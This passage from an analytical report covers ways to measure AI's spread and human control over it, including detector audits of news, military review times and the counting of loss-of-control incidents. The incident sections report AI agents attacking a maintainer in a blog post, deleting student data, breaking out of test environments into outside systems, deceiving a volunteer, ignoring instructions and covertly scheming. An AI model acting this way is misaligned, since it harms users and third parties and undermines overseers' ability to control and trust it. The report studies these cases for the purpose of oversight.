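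Some of the authors work for Pangram, which reports a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent on news. The paper also gives better evidence: Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1 percent, and an outside study found a rate of 0.08 percent. At these rates, false positives add about a tenth of a percentage point to the total. In a test on 1,000 articles, the rival detector GPTZero's labels matched 78 percent of Pangram's AI labels and 98 percent of its human ones. If GPTZero were right wherever the two differed, the total would still be a little under 9 percent, because the AI articles Pangram missed would nearly offset its false positives.

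The low figures in the audit are less reliable. Pangram flagged only 0.71 percent of news articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. If its false-positive rate were 0.1 percent, about 0.6 percent of articles would still be correctly flagged. A rate of 0.7 percent would barely change the national total, but it would account for nearly all the flagged articles in these three papers.

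Two recent studies of the web as a whole used the same public archive and the same open detector but got very different results. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) flagged 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for English-only pages from a month later.

| Audit | Sample | AI share | False positives on older human text |
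|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English web pages since 2021, including 10,000 from July 2026 | 10% in July 2026 | about 1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million web pages in all languages, 2019 to 2026 | 24% in August 2026, after correction | 4.5% English-only, 28.5% bilingual |

Unlike Pew, Visokay and colleagues correct for AI text that the detector misses, but this explains little of the gap between their estimates. If the detector caught 72 percent of AI pages, roughly its rate in English tests, Pew's 10 percent would rise only to about 13. Most of the gap probably comes from which pages each team included and the score at which it counted a page as AI. For example, Visokay and colleagues drop pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for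 the overall estimate looks far too narrow, since other reasonable choices can change a result by a factor of three.

The studies agree much more closely on patterns than on levels. Both find that AI text is growing quickly and is several times as common on .com sites as on government and university ones. A constant error rate can't create a rising trend, so trends are more reliable than levels here, as they were for antibiotic resistance. But error rates may not stay constant, since each new AI model writes a little differently and a detector may catch fewer of its texts.

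Part of the web is also too old for AI to have written it. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages published after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical of the rest.

AI text seems to be rarest where audiences are largest. Russell and colleagues found it in 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3 percent at smaller ones. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes another study, of more than 40,000 news articles, in which local and college papers adopted AI fastest. On the web, Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 11.6 percent for the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent for the least connected. Over their whole study period, the best-connected sites held 4.2 percent of pages, but someone following links at random would spend 30 percent of their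 time there. A simple count of pages or articles therefore probably overstates how much AI text people read, though it may not overstate the effect in a town whose only newspaper is a small one.

Counts from studies that weren't designed to measure AI use can mislead. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) compares detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram had flagged 188. This count is not evidence that newspapers' use of AI has doubled since 2025, because the sample was meant for comparing detectors and included opinion pieces, and Pangram had released a new version in the meantime. The study also uses Pangram's labels as the standard, so it can show whether detectors agree with Pangram but not whether they are right.

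### What a flagged article reveals about control

A flag from an AI detector is weak evidence about any single text. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, describes an essay that Pangram flagged as more than 70 percent AI-generated. The psychotherapist who wrote it denies using AI for it or for several other articles that Pangram flagged. Outsiders cannot determine from the text alone whether AI was used.

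A flag also doesn't show who was in charge. A reporter may have gathered every fact and asked AI to tidy the prose, or an editor may have published a machine's draft unread. Counting errors in published articles comes closer to measuring this. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 percent of the AI-labelled articles and 5 percent of the human-labelled ones. This suggests that many editors let AI drafts through without careful checking. However, the comparison counts only errors that reached readers, so it can't show what share of errors editors catch, as a test with planted errors would.

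AI can also shape an article before a reporter starts work. One story in the audit was human-written but contained a quotation that AI had apparently composed for the person quoted. Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* that 48 percent of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, about twice the rate of a year before. Aerts wrote the article for Pangram, which sells the detector used for the count, so another team should repeat it. If the count is roughly right, AI now helps companies choose how to present their news to reporters, and an audit of the finished articles would mostly miss this influence.

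### Undisclosed AI use

Russell and colleagues also checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found AI use disclosed in only seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12 percent of people in a nine-country Reuters Institute survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so readers would probably want to know when it is used.

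The higher apparent rate of AI disclosure in political advertising can't be fairly compared with the rate in newspapers, because researchers may miss convincing videos that have no label. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that more than 70 percent of 220 political videos made at least partly with AI did not say so. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had found the videos. Suppose the researchers found every labelled video but only half of the unlabelled ones. With 66 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos in the sample, the true number of unlabelled videos would be 308, or 82 percent of the total. The newspaper sample has less of this problem because the detector identified articles regardless of labels.

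Disclosure rates are worth tracking because they show whether readers can tell when AI was used. But they are a poor measure of how much AI a publisher uses. If a publisher doubled both its AI use and its disclosures, the rate would stay the same.

### Who chooses what people see

AI was selecting what people watched and read long before it could write well. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of viewing time. Platforms rarely publish such figures. A high figure does not prove that viewers have lost control, because someone who accepts ten suggested cooking videos has delegated ten choices but can still search for something else.

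Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers studying risks to society, such as harm to elections or public debate, can request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers could usefully request the monthly shares of viewing time that come from recommendations, from searches and from accounts people chose to follow. Platforms can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and a right to request data is much less useful than a published series.

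The act also requires these platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on a profile of the user. Few people may know about this option, so counting how many choose it would be a poor measure of how many want it. Researchers could instead run a small drill in taking choices back from the recommendation system. They would randomly assign volunteers to either version for a month, then compare what each group saw and how easily its members found what they were looking for.

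AI assistants control more than a recommended list does, because they choose the facts as well as the sources. In a survey Abu-Fadel describes, 38 percent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 percent in 2025. "Information" includes recipes and medical questions, so the share who use it for news is presumably lower. Some of the evidence on accuracy is self-reported. In a Pew survey cited by Russell and colleagues, 49 percent of Americans who get news from AI assistants said they had come across inaccurate information. Assistants control the agenda by leaving things out, and such surveys miss most omissions.

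Outsiders could test for omissions without special access. Each week, journalists would list the main developments in 50 news stories before consulting any AI. They would then ask several assistants the same questions, record which outlets each one cited, and count the developments it left out. A drop in the number of outlets cited, or the same omissions across rival assistants, would be a warning sign. The test would miss effects that depend on a user's earlier conversations, which only the AI companies can measure.

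### A human in the loop

A weapon has a "human in the loop" if it cannot attack until a person approves. This yes-or-no measure is a poor indicator by itself because the person's influence can shrink almost to nothing while their approval is still required.

Imagine three officers who each work eight hours a day and approve or reject every target that an AI system proposes. The most time they can give each target, on average, is

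time per decision = total minutes on duty / number of decisions.

Even when a person approves every attack, the time available to review each one depends on how many are proposed. Reviewers who work around the clock and consider one proposal at a time have 30 minutes for each if they receive 48 a day, three minutes if they receive 480, and 18 seconds if they receive 4,800.

The most discussed real example is Lavender, an Israeli military system whose role is disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said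 that analysts examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person reviews targets. Decision logs could show which account is right, but the military has not published them.

The first thing to record is therefore the time spent on each decision, with separate figures for each type of decision. Twenty seconds is alarmingly short for deciding whether to strike a house, but may be more than enough for a ship under missile attack. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, expects time pressure to affect national strategy too. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play out strategic contests and concluded that AI systems could exchange dozens of moves a day, leaving leaders as helpless observers. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran few scenarios.

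The share of recommendations that officers reject has the same ambiguity as a bank's override rate, and the ambiguity is harder to resolve in war. Planting a false target in a live operation could kill someone, so armed forces would have to measure the catch rate in exercises. Officers probably check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the catch rate in real operations. A second team can review real decisions afterwards, but it may never learn who was in a destroyed building.

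There is some reason to want these figures soon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models are old, but a later study of 12 newer ones found similar dangers, which better reasoning did not remove. An officer who accepts nearly all of such a system's advice would pass on its bias towards escalation.

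The criteria for selecting targets may matter more than any single approval. If software gives each person in a region a suspicion score, a cut-off of 0.9 might select 2,000 people and one of 0.8 might select 20,000. Whoever lowers the cut-off adds 18,000 possible targets at once, while each officer still sees one file at a time. Monitors would need a record of who set the cut-off, who set the limit on expected civilian deaths, and whether the software produced either number.

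The last measure is whether a unit can still do its job without the AI system. Armed forces have their own reason to test this, because an enemy may jam their communications. A unit could run the same exercise with and without AI and compare how many real targets and how many decoys it chose to attack. Even a good result would not guarantee that the delegation could be reversed, because a unit that can work without AI may still lose to an opponent that uses AI to act faster.

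### What public sources reveal about weapons

Official policies are easy to find but leave much unspecified. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs an online portal that collects national policies on military AI, which helps readers compare what governments have promised but not what they do.

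Procurement records show what armed forces buy. Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. But a contract rarely shows how commanders will configure the software or how often they will follow its proposals, and the most sensitive purchases are secret. The armed forces themselves may not know much more about the results. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on its programme to link forces and speed up decisions with AI. Auditors with security clearance would also be well placed to run the tests of how well officers check the software's output.

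The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a survey of autonomy in weapons in 2017, based on a dataset of several hundred systems. The survey is still useful as a catalogue of what weapons can do, but many air-defence systems have both a manual and an automatic mode, and the dataset can't show which one a crew used at a given time. Comparisons are also difficult because governments have not agreed on levels of autonomy, though researchers cited by Fujimoto and Benz want them to.

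Reports of operations, by contrast, concern real use, but they are hard to confirm. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. It said the weapons' programming allowed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and wreckage would look the same whether a drone or an operator had chosen the target. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve attacks.

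### The US–China statements

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. In China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America noted that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

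Bessent's wording contains two standards. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any" military decision AI systems make, but that the systems should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If only the narrower standard is firm, an AI system could carry out 500 small strikes alone, and nobody has said whether those would add up to a major action. He also spoke of "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, which might not cover an ordinary program that recognises tanks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

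Checking compliance would be harder than in nuclear arms control. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be physically identical, and a software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no comparable method exists for AI. They suggest it may be too early for arms control in the strict sense and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

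The two governments could start by publishing the same definition of a major military action and inviting each other's observers to exercises. They could also log every AI-assisted decision and exchange a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered an entry. After a disputed strike, either government could disclose its relevant entries and prove that nobody had altered them, but not that they were true or complete.

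Counting strikes from satellite images provides a rougher check. If an army carried out 5,000 separate strikes in a day and was known to have 20 officers who could approve them, each working eight hours, the officers had at most about two minutes to review each strike. If the maximum were only a few seconds, any claim of human judgement would be hard to believe. A longer maximum would not show that the officers had used judgement, because they might not have looked at the strikes at all.

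### Indicators for media and defence

| Sector | Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Collected now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media | AI-made share of uploads, articles or pages | AI's share of production | Platforms; researchers with detectors | Yes, by Deezer for music; in occasional audits for text |
| Media | AI-made share of listening or reading time | AI's share of consumption | Platforms and publishers | By Deezer for music; not in the text audits |
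| Media | Share of viewing and reading that follows a recommendation or an AI answer | AI's share of selection | Platforms and AI companies | No regular public series; researchers can request some data in the EU |
| Media | Share of AI-made items that say so | Whether audiences can tell | Researchers, from detectors and checks by hand | In occasional samples |
| Defence | Time per decision, by type of decision | Whether people have time to judge | Armed forces | No regular public figures |
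| Defence | Share of recommendations rejected, together with the catch rate in exercises | Whether officers really check | Armed forces; auditors could test the second | No regular public figures |
| Defence | Who sets and changes target criteria | Who sets the goals and options | Armed forces | General policies only |
| Defence | Performance in exercises without the AI system | Whether people could take decisions back | Armed forces, once they run the exercise | No regular public figures |

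## Counting incidents in which AI systems act against their users

An office that hands its decisions to AI leaves little public evidence, but when an AI agent deletes its user's files, the user often complains online. The Loss of Control Observatory searches for such complaints. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Newspapers now report the observatory's monthly counts.

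### From a post on X to an incident

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts incidents of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. It also counts behaviour that is covert but not in conflict with those wishes, or in conflict but not covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

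Software first searches X for posts that mention AI, contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The image or link may contain a transcript of what the AI did. Users can't alter a linked conversation, but they can fake a screenshot. Screenshots are still necessary because many agents work outside chat windows.

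A cheap language model then discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores each remaining post out of 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot, and scheming or related behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial and the behaviour may be minor.

In the last step, a program merges posts that describe the same event in similar words, or that name the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days of each other. The researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. They also removed cases that came from experiments.

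| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The paper's summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but they are simply the posts that the cheap model did not rule out.

The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that offered code to a widely used software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most incidents did little lasting damage, but in one of the worse ones, an agent deleted the systems that held two and a half years of students' work.

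### How far to trust the 698

The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

To test the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. This is a good result, but the comparison slightly favors Claude because averaging two people's scores removes some of the random error and makes the average easier to match.

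A test on 52 posts also cannot detect rare mistakes, which matter when only one post in 200 passes. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 1,000, the 183,420 posts would produce about 183 false incidents, or a fifth of the 895.

The trend is more reliable than the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. With the same error rate, and leaving duplicates aside, about 31 of the 65 and 53 of the 319 would be false. The remaining 34 and 266 would amount to an almost eightfold rise, so these errors would make the growth look smaller than it was.

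### What the 1.7-fold comparison controls for

The 4.9-fold rise may only reflect more people talking about misbehaving AI, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it with the growth in posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,400. The number of posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Among posts that passed the first screening, the share that scored 5 or more rose from about 0.21 to 0.61 percent.

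This comparison corrects for anything that raises all such posts in proportion, such as growth in X's audience or a general increase in complaints about AI, but not for a change in what people complain about. Suppose one in 1,000 screened posts about chatbots contains a credible incident, compared with one in 100 about agents, which can also take actions such as deleting things. If agents went from 12 to 57 percent of the posts, the credible share would rise from about 0.21 to 0.61 percent, even though neither chatbots nor agents behaved any worse.

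The paper's statistical tests show that day-to-day chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, but they do not rule out this or any other explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the cause could be worse behaviour, wider use of agents, or more people paying attention and posting good evidence.

### The July 2026 count

The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on figures the centre published in late August. The 94 percent rise made headlines, but it was so large in large part because June's count was low. July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was close to the 10.0 in the last month of the first study, which ended in March. The average over the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The series since February therefore looks more like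 a dip and a recovery than a steady climb.

News reports disagree about the period that the total covers. IT之家 reports 1,664 incidents identified by 9 August. Its headline assigns them all to 2026, but its text gives no starting date. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) also assigns more than 1,600 to 2026. Yet the observatory's data begin in October 2025, and the monthly figures are consistent with a total counted from either that month or January 2026. At most 379 of the 698 incidents in the first study can date from 2025, because the other 319 came in its final month. If the later total uses the same counting rules, the true figure for 2026 up to 9 August is between 1,285 and 1,664.

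Eastern Eye also reports that a growing share of cases are severe. That share may be more informative than the total, because it does not rise when people post more cases of every kind. But it can rise if people stop bothering to post minor ones.

### The denominator problem

A count of incidents shows how often AI systems misbehave only when someone divides it by how often people use them:

incident rate = incidents / uses.

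Suppose agents cause 150 known incidents in 10 million sessions one month, and 300 in 30 million sessions in a later month. Incidents have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 15 to 10 per million. Similarly, if people used agents 50 percent more in July than in February and March, an unchanged daily count in the observatory's figures would mean that the rate had fallen by a third.

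The incident rate is the better guide to whether developers are making agents more obedient. But people planning for the damage need the total count, since 300 incidents do more harm than 150 of the same kind, however many sessions went well.

The choice of denominator can determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. If the number of sessions doubles and each session contains three times as many actions, the number of actions grows sixfold. If incidents triple over the same period, the rate per session rises by 50 percent and the rate per action falls by half. This problem arises in practice because agents are working for longer at a stretch, so a monitoring system would do best to publish both rates.

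Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the number of incidents with the number of posts, not with the amount of agent use. AI companies could supply figures on agent use from their records.

### Noticing and posting

Use is only one of the things that stand between misbehaviour and a recorded incident:

recorded incidents = uses × share that go wrong × share that users notice × share they post × share that the screening catches.

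A change in any of the five factors changes the count. For example, the share of cases users noticed may have grown by 20 percent and the share of those they posted by 40 percent, while the screening stayed the same. The 4.9-fold rise would then mean that the share of uses that went wrong rose by about 46 percent if agent use doubled, but fell slightly if agent use tripled. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the observatory's data are compatible with either a rise or a fall in that share.

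Users may have become more or less willing to post about incidents. Two well-known AI companies disclosed serious incidents in the second half of July 2026, and the publicity may have prompted users to report behaviour they would earlier have dismissed. The observatory could check this from its daily counts, because an effect of the publicity should begin after the disclosures and not in early July. Familiarity would have the opposite effect, since a user whose agent ignores an instruction for the fifth time may no longer find it worth a post. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how openly they discuss problems.

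The people who post are also not typical users. According to Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work reported most of this year's cases. They read logs and know what a command does. An office worker whose assistant silently skipped half of a task might never find out. The cases that are counted therefore differ from those that are missed, as happens when hospitals test only patients whose treatment has failed.

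Missed cases are a particular problem here because scheming is covert by definition. The observatory mostly records attempts that users uncovered. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of an AI system misreporting its own reasoning, and they suggest that users may rarely be able to spot one. If agents became better at hiding what they do, the count would fall.

An AI system's honesty can also distort the count. Several of the paper's examples came to light, or became convincing, when the user confronted the system and it admitted what it had done. A developer who trained a model to make such admissions would add incidents to the record and look worse than a rival whose model denied everything. The admissions can also be unreliable, since a chatbot pressed to explain itself may invent a motive.

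Searching a second source, such as Reddit, and comparing the two lists of incidents would help to estimate how many posted incidents the observatory misses. An auditor could use the same method on government AI inventories. To find incidents that nobody noticed, monitors need the companies' own logs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. That is far more than the observatory's total, though many of the episodes might not meet its definition of an incident.

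### Databases built from the news

Older incident databases cover every kind of AI harm, from fraud to discrimination, and take most of their cases from the press. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that relying on the press favours novel or emotional stories and cases with measurable harm, such as a death. An agent that fakes its user's approval but does no damage is unlikely to make the news.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026. The database describes its contents as "public incidents", not as everything known to have happened. In June and July alone, the observatory recorded 464 incidents of one type. Editors add entries to the database after the event, so the 148 are not a count of what happened in those three months either, and the total would jump if editors cleared a backlog.

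The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts news events, while the observatory counts individual cases, so adding their totals would mix two different units. The monitor's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* treats the observatory's whole July total, more than 300 cases, as a single incident. An AI-generated explanation beside the entry lists injury to people among the harms, although the observatory stresses that most of its cases caused no significant harm. The OECD warns in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor may contain errors and omissions.

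### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Legal reporting requirements can capture incidents that users don't post about, provided the company detects them. Existing requirements apply mainly to severe outcomes.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have 2 to 15 days to report one, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider too slow for an emergency that may call for action within hours. Those deadlines apply to high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems until December 2027 or later. A separate rule already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold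 for AI agents* (Linford, 2026), the Office first used its enforcement powers under the Act in October 2026, when it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over breaches by their agents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident if it kills or injures someone. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state is to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

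If an agent wiped its user's inbox, probably neither law would require a report. Official totals could therefore be accurate and still stay close to zero while the observatory correctly records hundreds of cases a month.

| System | Source of cases | What one count means | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | One event that scores at least 5 out of 9 | Cases that users don't notice or post |
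| AI Incident Database | Public reports, largely news | One event that editors have entered | Technical cases with little visible harm |
| OECD monitor | News | One news event, which may cover hundreds of cases | Cases the press ignores |
| EU and California duties | AI companies | One event above a legal level of severity | Minor cases, and any the company fails to detect |

Researchers quoted by Eastern Eye want a broader duty requiring AI companies to monitor for serious loss-of-control incidents as well as report them. Monitoring is probably the more important requirement, since companies can't report incidents they haven't detected.

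### Warning levels and the mid-2026 incidents

A simple count gives a lost place in a gym class, one of the observatory's recent cases, the same weight as a break-in at a company. A warning level instead rates how serious the overall situation is. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0, AI systems operate normally. At Level 1, signs of loss of control appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. At Level 5, the mechanisms for controlling AI are fundamentally compromised.

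In August 2026 the institute applied the scale to three disclosures. OpenAI's agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its tests, including an attempt to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code.

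The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates these incidents at Level 2 because the agents affected real systems outside the tests and all three cases involved the same warning sign, acquiring resources without permission. It also notes that the agents seemed to be trying to finish their tasks rather than pursue a wider goal. It adds that in every case some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

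The rating is a reasonable description, but it came late by the institute's own definition. If isolated incidents in real use are enough for Level 2, the observatory's cases seem to have justified that rating months earlier. The scale is also too coarse to show a trend, since the level could have been 2 both when the observatory found 65 incidents a month and when it found 319. Level 2 does not trigger any particular response. The Institute for Security and Technology asks policymakers and companies to pay attention and answer its open questions, including what a standard disclosure should contain.

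A count would also have represented these incidents poorly. The Hugging Face break-in lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, so a database could record it as one incident or as thousands. The observatory's first study excluded tests, so its rules might have left out all three disclosures, even though these were among the most serious events of the year.

Unlike posts on X, Anthropic's search can provide a rate, which was one run in about 23,500. The rate applies only to those tests, but the total number of runs is known. Comparing models also requires knowing how many runs each had. In the UK figures, a Claude model carried out 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions and an OpenAI model the other two, but without the number of runs for each, we can't tell from these counts which is safer.

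AI companies tightened their restrictions on agents after the summer, but *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. If that is right, a fall in reported incidents next year could mean either that the restrictions work or that fewer breaches are detected.

### Why few incidents can accompany more delegation

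None of these systems records delegation that works as its owners intended. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, showed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Changes in work or the distribution of power seldom make a single news story that an editor could enter, so the low counts don't mean that AI hardly affects either. Measures of delegation have to come from other sources, such as decision logs and drills.

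The count of incidents can fall while delegation speeds up, because people hand more work to systems they have learned to trust. Suppose a firm gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year and employs ten people to check its work. The agent goes against instructions in one task in 1,000, which makes 100 incidents a year. A better version does so once in 100,000 tasks, so the firm gives it a million tasks a year and keeps one checker. Incidents drop from 100 to 10, but the firm now delegates ten times as much and has lost most of the people who could take the work back. The remaining checker is also less likely to notice the incidents that still occur.

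## Reading several sectors together

Decision logs, drills and incident counts mostly describe one organisation or one sector at a time. A system that covered finance, public administration, media and defence together could also look for suppliers they all depend on, changes too small to stand out in any one sector, and damage that spreads between sectors. No such system seems to exist, but financial supervisors have worked out part of a method for identifying shared suppliers.

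### The supply chain behind a chatbot

Two banks that buy chatbots from different companies may still depend on the same model, data centre and chips. In its case study of generative AI, the Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain into five layers:

| Layer | What it supplies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips | The most concentrated layer |
| Computing infrastructure | Mostly cloud services | A few global companies, with high switching costs |
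| Training data | Large collections of text and other material | Favours companies that already have many users |
| Foundation models | Trained models that others build on | Tends towards concentration |
| Applications | The tools that staff and customers use | Varies with the task |

One company often works in several layers, so a bank that stops using a cloud company's model may still run the replacement on that company's servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, reduce this dependence, although the bank still needs chips.

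The Board treats an AI service as critical if its failure could seriously damage a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. It suggests measuring concentration by counting the critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers, and measuring substitutability by estimating the time and cost of switching. The Board found little evidence that authorities study substitutability in depth. Authorities that assess criticality mostly rely on firms to rate their own systems, and surveys generally leave out the suppliers.

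Even good survey figures on suppliers are easy to misread. In 2024, British financial firms rated about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports a much larger number from the latest survey, but it is a share of highly material systems, not of third-party systems. Suppose firms use 400 third-party systems, and 64 of them, or 16 percent, are highly material. If the firms have 121 highly material systems in all, the same 64 make up 53 percent of them.

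### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is a supplier's share in percent. For three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20 percent,

HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

Squaring the market shares gives large suppliers extra weight. The index is close to zero when many small firms share a market and 10,000 when one firm has all of it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American authorities generally regard markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

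The published figures on AI suppliers are mostly too coarse for this formula. In the British surveys, the top three model providers accounted for 18 percent of the providers that firms named in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. A top-three share of 44 percent could mean an HHI anywhere from about 650, if the three are equal and the rest are tiny, to about 1,900, if one firm has nearly all of that share.

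Measured concentration also depends on the layer. If ten models each have a tenth of the market but all run on one company's cloud, the HHI is 1,000 for models and 10,000 for the cloud services they use.

### A supplier that looks tolerable in every sector

Suppose each of four sectors uses 100 units of AI work a day, and supplier A is the only supplier that serves more than one of them.

| Sector | A's share | Other suppliers | HHI | Units to replace if A fails |
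|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30% | Seven with 10% each | 1,600 | 30 |
| Public administration | 25% | Five with 15% each | 1,750 | 25 |
| Media | 20% | Eight with 10% each | 1,200 | 20 |
| Defence | 25% | Five with 15% each | 1,750 | 25 |

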